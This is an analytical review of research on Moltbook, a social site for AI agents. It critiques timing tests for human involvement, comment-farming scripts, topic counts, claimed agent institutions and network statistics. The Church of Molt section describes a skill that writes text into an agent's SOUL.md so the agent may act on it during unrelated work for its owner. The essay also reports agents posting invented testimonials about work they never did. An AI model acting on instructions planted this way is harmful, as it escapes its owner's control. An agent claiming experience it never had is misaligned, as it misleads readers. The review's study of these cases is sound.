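Li's test assumes that an agent left alone posts regularly. But a heartbeat only wakes the agent, and the model may find nothing worth posting. Suppose an agent posts with probability p each time it wakes. The number of wakes from one post to the next then has a mean of 1/p and a variance of (1 − p)/p², so

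$$CoV = \frac{\sqrt{1-p}\,/\,p}{1/p} = \sqrt{1-p}$$

The agent scores below 0.5 only if it posts on more than three quarters of its wakes. If it posts on half of them, it scores 0.71, which Li classifies as mixed, even when its owner has not interacted with it for a week.

The table applies the formula to hypothetical agents. None of the values come from Li's data.

| Posting pattern | Who or what starts each post | CoV | Li's class |
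|---|---|---|---|
| One post at every four-hour wake | Timer | 0 | Very regular |
| One post at half of all wakes, at random | Timer | 0.71 | Mixed |
| One post at a tenth of all wakes, at random | Timer | 0.95 | Mixed |
| Three posts in quick succession at every wake | Timer | 1.41 | Irregular |
| Intervals of 4, 4, 44 and 4 hours, with an outage in the middle | Timer | 1.24 | Irregular |
| 20 intervals of four hours, then 100 of half an hour | Timer | 1.20 | Irregular |
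| A post typed by hand every morning, at intervals of 24, 23, 25 and 24 hours | Owner | 0.03 | Very regular |

The case in the sixth row could easily have occurred, because Moltbook switched from visits every four hours to visits every half hour on 5 February, in the middle of Li's data. An agent that followed both schedules perfectly could be classified as human-influenced. The last row shows the opposite error, in which a human-prompted agent looks autonomous. Li acknowledges that a sophisticated operator could imitate a heartbeat by prompting at regular intervals, but an owner with a daily routine would do the same without trying.

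Even the agents Li classifies as autonomous do not fit the four-hour schedule well. They posted a median of 11.3 times a day, but a four-hour schedule allows only six visits. Many of them probably followed the later half-hour schedule or one their owners set.

A timing test could still be useful if it agreed with other evidence of human involvement, and in the first version of the paper Li reported that it did. The share of agents whose owners had no followers on X rose from 18.3% among very regular agents to 28.5% among very irregular ones, and posts by irregular agents scored higher for promotion and other supposed signs of prompting. Li argued that the timing measure would not be related to ownership or content if it were only picking up random variation. In the latest version, the relationship with content is no longer statistically significant, and the one with ownership is negligible.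 Li now describes the signals as independent, each capturing a different aspect of behaviour. That is possible, but by the reasoning of the first version, such weak relationships count against the test.

### The outage and the key reset

Without the other signals, the latest version relies mainly on a natural experiment. After the exposed database was discovered, Moltbook went offline and reset every agent's API key. When the site returned on 3 February, agents needed new keys to post again. Li reports that 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours were classified as human-influenced based on timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and concludes that the measure captures a real difference in how people operated their agents.

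After the reset, an agent that came back within six hours probably had an owner who noticed the outage and quickly installed the new key. But an early return doesn't show who wrote the agent's posts. That owner may then have left the agent to run on its timer for the rest of the week, while an owner who dictates every post may have been asleep when the site returned.

There is a more serious problem with the comparison. An agent that posted both before and after the outage has one very long interval in its record, as in the fifth row of the table. The only intervals that Li reports removing are those shorter than one second. If the outage interval stayed in, it would have raised the CoV of every agent that returned. For n ordinary four-hour intervals and one of 44 hours, the formula gives

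$$CoV = \frac{10\sqrt{n}}{n+11}$$

This falls below 1 only after 77 ordinary intervals, or nearly 13 days of posting, but fourteen days minus the outage leave room for only 73. Every agent that posted exactly every four hours on both sides of the outage would therefore count as human-influenced, however little its owner did. Agents that posted on only one side would not be affected. The early returners may have scored high because they returned, in which case the natural experiment does not validate the measure. Someone with Li's data could check this quickly by rerunning the classification without the outage interval.

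The comparison figure of 36.9% is also out of date. Apart from rounding, it matches the share of human-influenced agents in the first version, but that share is 54.8% in the latest version. The excess among early returners is therefore smaller than it looks.

Li also gives two conflicting accounts of who came back first. In the abstract, Li says that human-influenced agents did. Elsewhere, Li divides the data into shorter windows and finds that the autonomous share was 9.2% from 30 January to 2 February, 47.9% from 3 to 6 February and 39.3% from 7 to 10 February. Li attributes the jump to heartbeat-driven agents, which supposedly needed no manual reconfiguration and resumed before human operators did. But the reset applied to every key, so those agents would have needed reconfiguration too. A simpler explanation for part of the jump is that the later windows don't contain the outage. The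 low figure for the first days is better evidence for Li's view, since many owners had only just installed their agents and were presumably trying them out.

The length of the outage is uncertain. Li puts it at 44 hours, but the times given, 17:35 on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February, are about 68 hours apart. The introduction to the paper's first version gives the start date as 1 February, which would make the outage 44 hours long. Li discloses that the study took less than three weeks, relied heavily on AI tools for the analysis, and may contain errors.

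### Were the viral stories "overwhelmingly human-driven"?

That is how the abstract describes the stories that made Moltbook famous. To trace six of them, Li searched for keywords, took the earliest matching post or comment, and looked up the CoV of the account that posted it. Li also compared how common each subject was before and after the outage.

| Subject | CoV of first account | Share before and after outage | Li's verdict |
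|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Above 1.0 | 10.2% to 4.0% | Human |
| Crustafarianism, a crustacean-themed religion | Above 1.0 | 0.51% to 0.18% | Human |
| Cryptocurrency | Above 1.0 | Fell 2.5-fold | Human |
| Hostility to humans | 0.88 | 0.43% to 0.06% | Human |
| Talk of "my human" | Unknown | 17.2% to 4.4% | Suggested by the site |
| Secret languages | Unknown | 0.75% to 0.48% | Mixed |

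In the first version of Li's paper, three of the six stories began with accounts whose timing was irregular, one with a mixed account, and two with accounts that Li could not classify. The latest version counts four stories as human because Li changed the rule. Originally, a story counted as human only if the timing of its first account had a coefficient of variation (CoV) above 1.0. Now a story counts as human if its subject became less than half as common after the outage, which moves the story about hostility to humans from mixed to human.

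The new rule would also apply to "my human", which fell almost fourfold. Li makes an exception because Moltbook's own instructions suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. The exception is sensible, but it shows that a subject can decline for reasons other than the absence of human prompting. Public interest may have shifted, or other kinds of post may have displaced it. Promotional posts grew from 20.1% to 28.0% over the same period, which Li takes as a sign that owners with commercial interests came back fastest. If both a decline and an increase count as evidence that humans were driving a subject, we can't use the outage to distinguish human-driven subjects from others.

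Li also stresses that no viral story began with a clearly autonomous account, but this would be unsurprising even if timing had nothing to do with who starts one. Only four of the first accounts had a known CoV, and 15.3% of classifiable agents count as autonomous, so the chance of finding no autonomous account among the four would be 0.847⁴, or about 51%.

Searching for the earliest keyword match is also a poor way to find the origin of a story. The keywords for consciousness included "awareness" and "existence", and the first match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, which may have had no influence on the posts that later made the news. The models behind these agents are trained and readily write posts like it, although Li considers it too sophisticated for "an untrained system" and more consistent with careful human composition. Even for the right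 post, the CoV can't show whether a human ordered that particular post on 28 January, because it describes how an account behaved over two weeks.

Humans may well have started most of these stories. An invitation to join the Church of Molt, with exactly 63 seats for prophets, reads like a person's joke, though a model told to be funny could also have written it. Li's data are compatible with heavy human involvement but do not establish it for any of the six stories.

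Li estimates that human influence fades quickly once agents start replying, halving every 0.58 steps down a chain of replies, and that the characteristics of autonomous threads halve every 0.72 steps. The main evidence is word counts. In threads started by human-influenced accounts, the average length fell from 119 words in the post to 65 in the first replies and 16 in the replies to those. This may only mean that replies are shorter than posts. In threads started by autonomous accounts, the average went from 67 words to 68 and then 38. Because it did not fall in the first step, a half-life of 0.72 steps describes it poorly. A human's prompt could also influence the subject of a thread without affecting its length.

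### The four accounts behind a third of the comments

The evidence for account farming is much stronger. Four accounts (EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone) posted 131,399 comments, or 32.4% of those that Li had collected by 5 February. Nearly all of their comments with a readable date came on that day, at a combined rate of more than one per second. Comments from at least two of the four appeared on 877 posts, with a median gap of 12 seconds. The accounts mostly chose new posts with fewer than ten upvotes, where an early comment is easier to see.

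Somebody almost certainly ran a script to post these comments, since nobody typed them by hand and four unrelated agents are unlikely to have appeared together so often. Li states that a single human controlled all four accounts, which is likely but less certain. Li also found that their comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, which could mean that several people ran them or that one person deliberately varied the prompts.

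The 32% figure also applies only to the site's first days. By 10 February the site had 3.86 million comments, according to the latest version of the study, and the four accounts' output would be about 3.4% of that total. The four accounts almost stopped commenting after 5 February, and other fast accounts partly replaced them. One of these, ClaudeOpenBot, posted 8,337 comments in about ten hours. Li also collected 174,282 comments with no author's name, which nobody can trace to an operator from the public data.

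These four accounts are hard to place on a scale from autonomous to human-influenced. A person directed the campaign to flood the site, but no person chose the individual comments, and an agent with its own judgement may not have chosen them either. Li excluded comments from the CoV partly because these accounts would have distorted it. The measure treats irregular timing as a sign of human prompting, but scripts that run in bursts also produce irregular timing.

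The same problem affects one of Li's examples of human-influenced content, a group of 118 identical posts offering "Karma for Karma". All came from very irregular accounts, but 118 copies of one message look more like a script's output than the work of people prompting agents one post at a time.

### Other ways to attribute posts

Zerhoudi and colleagues came closest to replicating Li's test. They calculated the same coefficient, combining posts and comments, for the 100 most active accounts that were still posting at the end of their data. They classified accounts scoring 0.7 or higher as irregular, and 99 of the 100 did. By Li's reasoning, this would suggest a great deal of human prompting. Zerhoudi and colleagues concluded the opposite, because the accounts typically acted again within four minutes, and many within one. They are probably right that no person keeps this up for long. Very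 active accounts are unusual, so the result is weak evidence of how accurate Li's test is for ordinary agents, but it shows that fully automated accounts can have irregular timing.

Another way to estimate human direction is to check what time of day agents are active. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) examined the 20 most active agents and found that none spread its activity evenly over 24 hours. Several did nearly everything within a window of two to six hours. This could reflect an owner's free time, but an owner can also restrict heartbeats to certain hours, and a script may run for only an afternoon. The statistical test is also so sensitive that it rejected an even spread for an agent called DaveChappelle, whose activity had an entropy of 4.56 bits, compared with 4.58 for a perfectly even spread.

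Lewis looks for gaps between messages that are too short for a human to have typed the second one. An agent called Dominus, known for a long post on whether it was conscious, once published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. Lewis argues that such gaps "rule out human puppeteering". They do rule out someone typing live into the site, but an owner could have told the agent to write about consciousness, or a script could have published two texts that a person wrote earlier. Lewis also concedes that the timing of the post on consciousness does not prove it was automated.

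Lewis also argues that no model available in Moltbook's first week could have learned about the site in training, so an agent that described its situation there accurately must have got the information from its context. This is convincing, but the context includes anything the owner typed as well as Moltbook's instructions and other agents' posts. The argument therefore doesn't show whether the agent got the information from the site or from its owner.

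Lewis also objects to how the press reported Li's study. News outlets reported it as evidence that humans were behind the manifestos and the spam, and ignored that Li had also found agents that seemed to run by themselves. In the first version of the study, Li wrote that tens of thousands of agents were reading and answering one another in less conspicuous exchanges. The Network Contagion Research Institute, which studies online manipulation, had looked at about 47,000 posts from the site's first three days and judged attribution "fundamentally ambiguous". Li presented the timing test as a way to resolve that ambiguity, but the institute's judgment still seems about right for individual posts.

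### What owners' logs would add

Li points out that researchers lack posts whose origin is known. The agents' owners have much of this information. An OpenClaw transcript shows whether a turn began with a heartbeat or with a message from the owner, and what that message was. If the owner also keeps old copies of the workspace files, those copies show which standing instructions applied when the agent posted.

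With logs from a few hundred owners, researchers could sort posts by how much the owner had decided, from posts the owner dictated to posts on subjects the model chose itself. They could then calculate how often each timing test misclassifies posts. They could also identify posts that bypassed the agent. If a post appears on Moltbook under the agent's name but the transcript contains no request to publish it, someone else used the agent's key.

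Logs can also show whether an agent's claims about its own activities are true. *Moltbook: After The First Weekend*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses a hypothetical agent that complains about having to work on a cryptocurrency site for its human, and whether the complaint corresponds to anything real. The owner's transcripts would show whether the agent had ever done such work.

Researchers who run their own agents already have records of what they told each agent and when. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* describes an experiment in which researchers varied the short prompt that started each session. They also restarted agents manually, which would have disturbed the timing of posts even though no human wrote them. A study like this can test Li's measure on known cases, but it can't show how common each kind of owner is on Moltbook. That would require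 logs from ordinary owners, and those who dictate their agents' posts are probably the least likely to share them.

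## What do the agents write about, and did they build institutions?

Several research teams sorted Moltbook's early posts by subject, which is possible even when nobody can tell who decided on a post. One team reported that the agents had developed governments, economies and a religion within days. The posts do mention all of these, but agents don't create a government just by writing that it exists.

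### What the posts are about

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made an early large count in *Humans welcome to observe*, using 44,411 posts published before 1 February. Two researchers sorted a random sample of 381 posts by subject and harmfulness. GPT-5.2 labelled the same sample, matched the researchers' labels with 91.9% accuracy, and then labelled the rest.

| Category | What it covers | Share of posts |
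|---|---|---|
| Socializing | Greetings, casual chat, networking | 32.4% |
| Viewpoint | Philosophy, aesthetics and power, but not the agent's own identity | 20.3% |
| Technology | Tools, interfaces, bug reports | 11.8% |
| Identity | The agent's own memory, consciousness or existence | 11.1% |
| Promotion | Project launches, announcements, recruitment | 10.0% |
| Economics | Tokens, tips, trading signals | 9.0% |
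| Spam | Test posts and flooding | 3.4% |
| Politics | Governments, policies, political figures | 1.4% |
| Other | Everything else | 0.6% |

The share of philosophy is either 20% or 31%, depending on whether an agent's questions about its own consciousness count.

Jiang and colleagues labelled 18.6% of posts as harmful: 10.4% were toxic, 6.7% manipulative and 1.4% malicious, such as scams. These figures are less reliable than the ones for subjects. In a first trial on 100 posts, the two researchers agreed well about subjects but only moderately about harm, and they had to rewrite their guidelines. One post labelled manipulative invites agents to join the "Church of MEOWL" and promises to spare token holders "when Skynet rises", but it could just as well be a joke. Of the posts about technology, 93% were safe, compared with only 40% of those about politics.

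More than 60% of the harmful posts appeared in a single hour, starting at 16:00 UTC on 31 January. The published counts are detailed enough to take that hour out:

| Label | All posts | Without the peak hour |
|---|---|---|
| Socializing | 32.4% | 30.4% |
| Viewpoint | 20.3% | 16.3% |
| Economics | 9.0% | 10.1% |
| Harmful | 18.6% | 8.8% |

Jiang and colleagues found that content was generally more harmful in busier hours, and they compare the peak to a crowd in which individuals lose their own judgement. They also found that an agent called Hackerclaw published 4,535 nearly identical posts, seconds apart, with slogans such as "AI Agents United – No more humans". One script could have produced these posts, and if most of them fell in the peak hour, they would explain most of that hour's harmful content without any agents losing their judgement.

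Hackerclaw's posts also show a problem with the categories. They are obviously spam, but the spam category contains only 1,496 posts in total, so GPT-5.2 must have put at least 3,000 of Hackerclaw's posts in other categories. Some of the posts counted as socializing or philosophy are therefore the same slogan repeated by one agent.

About 84% of the posts come from 31 January, so the table mostly describes one day. Jiang and colleagues report that the site diversified quickly, with socializing falling from 61.5% of posts on 28 January to 31.8% on 31 January. However, the first figure is based on 39 posts, most of them presumably greetings from agents that had just arrived.

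Other teams derived their categories from the posts. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, started with 122,438 posts up to 4 February and removed non-English posts and those with one-word titles. A program grouped the rest into 150 clusters by the similarity of their titles, and two researchers sorted the clusters into six themes: identity and consciousness, tools and infrastructure, markets, community coordination, security, and helping humans. The posts were mostly neutral in tone.

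Clustering can reveal subjects that nobody thought of in advance, but people still have to name the clusters. Li and colleagues called one of them "Agents Observing Sentience to Seek Karma Reinforcement", which assumes a motive that no title can establish. Clusters may also reflect the language or format of posts rather than their subject. The largest of the 118 topics in *Let There Be Claws* consists entirely of posts in Chinese, and three of the ten largest consist of commands for creating cryptocurrency tokens.

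*How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (Wieczorek, 2026) looked at a much narrower sample of 357 posts about science and their 2,526 replies. Even there, many discussions were about the agents' own memory, learning and capacity for self-reflection. Posts about the consciousness and ethics of AI agents were well received, while posts about human culture got less attention. The sample was chosen for its subject, so it can't show how common science is on Moltbook.

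### A society in five days?

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) makes the boldest claim about what the agents built, that they "spontaneously" developed institutions in three to five days. The claim is based on a keyword search for ten social categories in a public archive of 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments, written by 27,269 agents from 28 January to 5 February. The search found 99,952 mentions of governance, 99,379 of the economy, 46,965 of group identity and 19,988 of religion.

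In their account, the agents first bonded as a group, then built institutions on days three and four, and had a "stable society" from day five. By then, 33% of the discussion concerned governance and 37% the economy. But the archive covers only nine days, so this society was stable for five days at most. If day one was 28 January, the first three of those days overlap with the outage that ended on 3 February.

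A keyword search can't distinguish a post that founds a government from one that makes fun of it, and it can also match unrelated posts. Zhang and colleagues found cryptocurrency keywords in 55.5% of posts, while Jiang and colleagues classified 9% as economics. One of the keywords was "MOLT", which is part of the site's name and appears in 44,094 posts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in their paper that this inflates the figure, but on their project page they still write of pump-and-dump schemes "involving 55% of all posts".

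Their measure of attitudes to humans has the opposite problem. They count 13,644 pro-human posts and only 646 anti-human ones, a ratio of 21 to 1. In the same period, Hackerclaw alone published seven times as many anti-human posts, with slogans like "No more humans". Either the archive lacks those posts or the keywords missed them, and including them would lower the ratio to less than 3 to 1. Most agents may well be friendly to humans, but the ratio is a poor measure of how friendly they are.

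Zhang and colleagues report some of the best evidence against their own claim. Submolts with at least one post had a median lifespan of 1.8 hours. An agent called AmeliaBot had automatically reserved 30.1% of submolts, and only a tenth of those ever received a post. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether agents coordinate around shared beliefs or reproduce patterns from their training data. They call the site's sociability an illusion, mainly because agents rarely answer each other.

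Mentions are therefore a poor test of whether an institution exists. A better test is whether it has roles, whether its rules change what members do, and whether it continues after its founder stops posting.

### The Church of Molt

Crustafarianism, the religion of the Church of Molt, is the most famous candidate for an institution built by agents. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, a person called rk claims that their agent started the religion's submolt "while I slept". Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* also credits one person's agent with creating the religion and its website. If rk is right, no human ordered the founding post that night, but the agent's standing instructions could still have suggested it. The keyword search in *The Moltbook Illusion* can't show who was first, as with the other viral stories.

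The founding agent, Memeothy, became the First Prophet, and the first 64 agents to join became the 64 Prophets. The church has five tenets, beginning with "Memory is Sacred", and a scripture that members add verses to. One version opens, "In the beginning was the Prompt, and the Prompt was with the Void". Zhang and colleagues also describe a lobster god called Lorb and a doctrine that memory survives through backups of SOUL.md.

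Agents can join the church by installing a skill and running its script. According to ClawHub's *Church of Molt*, the script registers the agent on the church's website, saves its login details, writes a memory file and adds text to SOUL.md. OpenClaw loads SOUL.md in every session, so a member might act on the church's text while sorting its owner's mail, without having been persuaded of anything. ClawHub's audit at one point labelled the skill "Suspicious".

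The church has roles, but they don't seem to involve much. At first, prophets were allowed to write scripture. Later, when all 64 seats were taken, ClawHub listed a version in which newcomers became "Devout Crustafarians" and submitted a verse on joining. According to a later skill, the church has more than 850 members and 1,200 verses. If every member wrote one verse to join, only about 350 verses remain, so most members probably never wrote a second.

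It is much harder to show that the tenets alter behaviour. *Moltbook: After The First Weekend* proposes a good test, which is whether members of a religion that forbids tool use on the Sabbath actually stop using tools, including in their ordinary work. This kind of test is hard to apply to Crustafarianism because its first tenet requires something agents already do. OpenClaw's instructions tell agents to save their memories, so a Crustafarian that takes careful notes may just be following AGENTS.md. Finding an effect of the religion would require comparing the same agent's notes before and after it joined. The documented actions of members are registering, submitting verses and changing their own files.

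The later skill makes the rules weaker still. It describes its texts as "optional prompts, not default operating instructions". Agents may join only if their operator has explicitly asked them to, and they need approval before sharing the installation command with other agents. ClawHub's *Crustafarianism*, an audit of this skill, describes changes to the workspace as optional. These precautions are sensible, but they make membership the operator's choice and prevent agents from recruiting on their own.

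According to the later skill, the church was "built in 34 days" and was still growing, so it was active in March or later, far longer than the typical submolt. But a website and a skill can stay online without any agent posting, and the membership figures are the church's own. Zhang and colleagues counted 153 posts and 51 subscribers in its submolt during the first nine days, very few for a religion that was in the news worldwide. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for self-spreading ideas on Moltbook and found several attempts, but no evidence of a very successful one.

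The Church of Molt therefore has roles on paper and a lasting website. It does not clearly pass the other two parts of the test, because its rules have no demonstrated effect on members' work and its survival may depend on the founder's owner. *After The First Weekend* also suggests that a human may have helped it outlast other religions on the site, since agents there were much better at founding things than at continuing them.

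### A republic, a king and a currency

There is less evidence that the Claw Republic, which declared itself the "first government & society of molts", functioned as an institution. Astral Codex Ten describes a manifesto and a submolt that one agent created. A manifesto can define offices and laws, but showing that the republic governed any agents would require a case where one obeyed a ruling that conflicted with its own plans.

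On 31 January an agent called Shellraiser declared itself king in a post that received 316,857 upvotes. Within minutes a rival, KingMolt, claimed to be the rightful ruler. Jiang and colleagues argue that such posts coordinate agents by giving them a leader and a simple choice between loyalty and disloyalty. As evidence, they cite a rise in hourly philosophical posts from 179 to 213, and in hourly social posts from 328 to 358, around the time of Shellraiser's post. The whole site was growing quickly that day, so both would probably have risen anyway.

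Shellraiser had the title of king but no known laws, and the upvotes aren't evidence that it had followers either. Only 12,684 agents had posted or created a submolt by the end of that day, about one for every 25 upvotes. *After The First Weekend* infers that Shellraiser's owner had found a way to create unlimited votes, likely to promote a Shellraiser cryptocurrency with a claimed value of $4.35 million.

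The CLAW token comes closer to an institution than either government. An agent mints it by posting a short command in a fixed format, and this rule clearly affects what accounts post. Zhang and colleagues found one command posted verbatim 2,411 times under 136 agent names. Similar commands still filled much of m/general in the data that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected up to March, so the practice lasted.

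But an economy needs agents that trade with each other, not just mint tokens, and 136 accounts posting the same line could belong to one owner who hopes to sell the tokens to humans. The rule that accounts followed most closely was also the easiest to automate, and a script with no language model could have followed it just as well.

### Why it looks like a society

Language models are trained partly on text from Reddit, where people have been founding joke religions and imaginary countries for years. Moltbook looks like Reddit, so a model that continues the text it is given will tend to produce the same kinds of post. Other sites for agents support this explanation. On AgentChan, a parody of the forum 4chan, agents used 4chan's typical formatting, though they weren't especially offensive. A site's format apparently has a strong influence on how agents write, but it doesn't determine everything.

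Training data can also lead agents to write convincingly about things that never happened. One agent on Moltbook thanked another for a new way of working and wrote that it used to spend weeks debating software architecture. *After The First Weekend* points out that agents of this kind had existed for only a few weeks. The post reads like a human's testimonial, and it isn't evidence that the agent changed how it works.

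Much of the rest comes from the site and the framework. The agents run on a lobster-themed program and post on a site named after molting. Each has a file called SOUL.md and a memory that is regularly cut short. A lobster religion about preserving memory needs few ideas from outside that context. Many agents could have come up with parts of it independently and would then look like believers in a shared faith. Moltbook's instructions also suggested some subjects, such as help an agent had given its human. Researchers could test how much the setting contributes by giving the same agents a forum with a different format and no lobster theme.

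Most people saw only screenshots that somebody had picked for being strange or alarming, and some of those were fake. The Crustafarian church then used the attention to promote itself, and its later skill advertises its coverage in the New York Times and the Guardian. In the data of Zhang and colleagues, only about one post in 900 came from the Crustafarianism submolt. Someone reading at random would probably have gone through nearly 300 greetings and other social posts before finding one, many of them along the lines of "Another check-in from the main session! Happy to be here!"

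## Does the network of agents have the structure of a community?

A greeting on Moltbook leads to a relationship only if another agent answers it and the two stay in contact. Researchers can check this by recording which agents answer which, even if they don't know who decided on the posts. They turn the posts and replies into a network, with a point for each agent and a tie between any two that have had contact. The results depend heavily on what counts as contact.

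### Two networks from the same threads

Suppose five agents, A to E, take part in three threads. A posts a poem, and B, C and D comment on it. B posts another poem, and A and C comment. E posts a third, and only D comments.

One method draws a tie from each commenter to the author of the post. This gives six ties: B→A, C→A, D→A, A→B, C→B and D→E. Reciprocity is the share of ties that have a matching tie in the other direction. Only A and B commented on each other's posts, so

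$$reciprocity = \frac{2}{6} \approx 0.33$$

Clustering measures how often two contacts of the same agent are also in contact with each other. If we ignore direction, the example has five links: A–B, A–C, A–D, B–C and D–E. A has three pairs of contacts, and B, C and D have one pair each, which makes six pairs. In three of these pairs the two contacts are linked to each other, because A, B and C form a triangle that is counted once for each of its agents. Clustering is therefore 3/6, or 0.5.

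The other method links everyone who took part in the same thread. This links D to B and C, although they only commented on the same poem. Clustering rises to 12/15, or 0.8, and reciprocity becomes meaningless because the links have no direction. The effect grows with the size of the thread. A hundred agents that comment on one post without replying to each other would all be linked, so they would look like a perfectly close-knit group.

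Two more measures describe how unequal a network is. The Gini coefficient is 0 if every agent has the same amount of something and approaches 1 if one agent has nearly all of it. In the example, the agents received 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0 comments, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.53. A network has a core-periphery structure if a small group has dense links within itself and most other agents connect mainly to that group. To find the core, researchers can repeatedly remove every agent with fewer than a chosen number of links. If the minimum is two, E drops out first. That leaves D with one link, so D drops out next, and A, B and C remain as the core.

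### Early results from Moltbook

*Let There Be Claws* covers 20,040 posts and 192,410 comments from 28 January to 8 February. Its commenter-to-author network has 14,067 agents and 109,032 ties, but only 520 pairs commented on each other's posts, a reciprocity of 0.95%. Clustering was 0.026. When the researchers instead linked all agents that had posted in the same submolt, clustering was 0.991, mainly because so many agents had posted in m/general. The site can therefore look either close-knit or barely connected, depending on which clustering figure is quoted.

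Zerhoudi and colleagues found 18,855 mutual pairs among 1,151,825 ties from 27 January to 9 March. Each pair contains two ties, so reciprocity was 3.3%. The longer period probably explains part of the difference from *Let There Be Claws*, since a tie counts as returned no matter how late the reply comes. In *Let There Be Claws*, reciprocity on a typical single day was about 0.45%, half the figure for all twelve days.

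The definition of a tie also matters. *Let There Be Claws* counts only direct comments on posts as ties, up to 100 per post. If B comments on A's post and A replies to that comment, the reply does not create a tie from A to B, even though replying to each other this way is the most natural way for two agents to talk.

The measure probably doesn't miss many such exchanges, because there seem to have been few of them. Zerhoudi and colleagues, who collected some of the nested replies, found that 91.4% of authors whose posts received comments never commented in their own threads. In 85.6% of threads with comments, no comment received a reply, though this figure may be too high because their crawler missed some deep replies. For most of this period, Moltbook's checklist for agents didn't include looking at comments on their own posts.

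The clusters that algorithms find are also weak evidence of communities. In the comment network of *Let There Be Claws*, 69.6% of links ran between clusters. The study also mapped the 100 agents with the strongest links through shared submolts. The tightest group was 14 accounts that promoted the cryptocurrency Nano, with names such as XNO_Scout and XNO_Advocate_Bot. These accounts look more like an advertising campaign than a community of enthusiasts, though they could be either.

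### Concentration and fragility

Upvotes were distributed much less equally among agents than posts were. In *Let There Be Claws*, the Gini coefficient was 0.601 for posts per agent but 0.992 for upvotes. The top 1% of accounts received 97% of upvotes. One post had 886,840 upvotes, probably including many fake votes of the kind described earlier. Without the 16 most upvoted accounts, the Gini coefficient for upvotes falls to 0.837.

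Zerhoudi and colleagues put the inequality in upvotes per agent at 0.901 in one passage and 0.931 in another. The most popular post in their data had only 7,858 upvotes, although the data cover the same early days. Moltbook may have deleted the inflated posts or corrected their totals in the meantime. Attention was still very unequal, but 0.992 is a poor estimate of how unequally it was divided among real agents.

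Sodano and colleagues examined 39,924 agents and 1.54 million comments. The median agent received comments from six others, and the average was 14. The median agent wrote one comment, while the most active wrote 120,969, about 8% of the total. The accounts with the most ties are therefore mainly prolific commenters, and at least some of them are scripts like the comment farms described earlier.

Sodano and colleagues found a core of only 0.9% of agents, or about 360. They also found that the network withstood the removal of random agents fairly well but was highly vulnerable to the loss of its best-connected agents, especially those that commented on many others.

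This fragility is less serious than it sounds, because agents on Moltbook find posts through the feed and don't need an existing tie to read or answer one. If the most prolific commenters disappeared, many ties would vanish from the researchers' map, but the other agents could still reach each other. The result does show that a few accounts can make the network look well connected, and their owners could switch them off at any time.

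### Comparisons with human networks

*Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) is the longest comparison of Moltbook with Reddit. It covers 3.25 million posts and 17.7 million comments by 183,565 agents on Moltbook, from the site's launch to 31 July. The Reddit data are 1.08 million posts and 3.12 million comments by 121,999 people from January to July 2008, the first six months in which Reddit users could create their own communities.

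Di Ciocco and colleagues counted the patterns of ties among groups of three users on Moltbook and Reddit. The only pattern clearly more common on Moltbook than on Reddit was one agent commenting on the posts of two others that had no contact with each other. Most other patterns were more common on Reddit, including those in which two users commented on each other's posts. The researchers conclude that Moltbook agents mostly broadcast, while Reddit users exchange ideas.

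The conclusion may well be right, but a few accounts can dominate this kind of count. An agent that comments on *n* others who have no contact with each other produces n(n − 1)/2 examples of the pattern, so commenting on five produces 10. The most prolific commenter in *Let There Be Claws* commented on 3,473 agents, which could produce about 6 million. A few scripts could therefore make the whole site look like a broadcast network even if most agents behaved like Reddit users.

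Another of their results doesn't depend on these scripts. About 75% of Moltbook agents never wrote a comment, compared with 59% of the Reddit users. Agents that never wrote a comment could receive comments but didn't return any.

In *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies*, Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026) took the other approach and treated each thread as a group. They compared Moltbook with Reddit, the question site Stack Overflow, Enron emails, co-authors of scientific papers, and conference attendees whose badges recorded who stood close together. Their main measure is one minus the Gini coefficient within a group, so a score of 1 means perfect equality. Moltbook scored 0.413, Reddit 0.524 and the conference 0.691. They call the low score a "topological collapse", in which a few hubs attract spectators who ignore each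 other.

The score compares how many threads the members of a group joined across the entire site, although this description suggests that it compares how much each contributed to the discussion at hand. Three agents who contribute equally to an argument get a low score if one of them is also active in 200 other threads. The count also treats authors and commenters alike, so it can't show whether the hubs are popular authors or prolific commenters. The evidence from Sodano and colleagues suggests they are commenters.

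The human data also make people look more equal than they are, because people who each appear only once look equal. The published totals work out to an average of 1.4 threads per Reddit user in the sample, 1.1 per Stack Overflow user and about 21 per Moltbook agent. Enron employees appeared in about seven emails each, and their Gini was 0.727, not far below Moltbook's 0.863. The conference groups averaged 68 members, too many to all stand within 1.5 metres of each other, so each group probably combined many separate conversations.

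Lu and colleagues attribute the collapse to the design of the site rather than to the agents. As evidence, they report that 22 language models produced the same equality score when the groups were arranged the same way. But the experimenters decided which agents met, so the score could hardly have depended on the model.

Lu and colleagues also report that 93.5% of Moltbook posts received no replies, while Zerhoudi and colleagues put the share without comments at 59.6%. Most of this gap is probably due to comments missing from Lu and colleagues' data. They had 3.2 million comments for January to March, while Zerhoudi and colleagues had collected 6.7 million by 9 March.

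The table lists the main results. A random network here has the same number of agents and ties, but the ties are placed by chance.

| Measure | Moltbook | Comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity, 28 January to 8 February | 0.95% | 0.055% in a random network | *Let There Be Claws* |
| Reciprocity, 27 January to 9 March | 3.3% | 30–60% in earlier work on human communities | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
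| Clustering, commenters linked to authors | 0.026 | 0.001 in a random network | *Let There Be Claws* |
| Clustering, all posters in a submolt linked | 0.991 | 0.62 in a random network | *Let There Be Claws* |
| Gini of upvotes per agent, to 8 February | 0.992 | 0.601 for posts per agent | *Let There Be Claws* |
| Gini of upvotes per agent, to 9 March | 0.901 or 0.931 | None | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
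| Share of agents in the core | 0.9% | None | Sodano and colleagues |
| Agents that never commented, to 31 July | 75% | 59% on Reddit in 2008 | Di Ciocco and colleagues |
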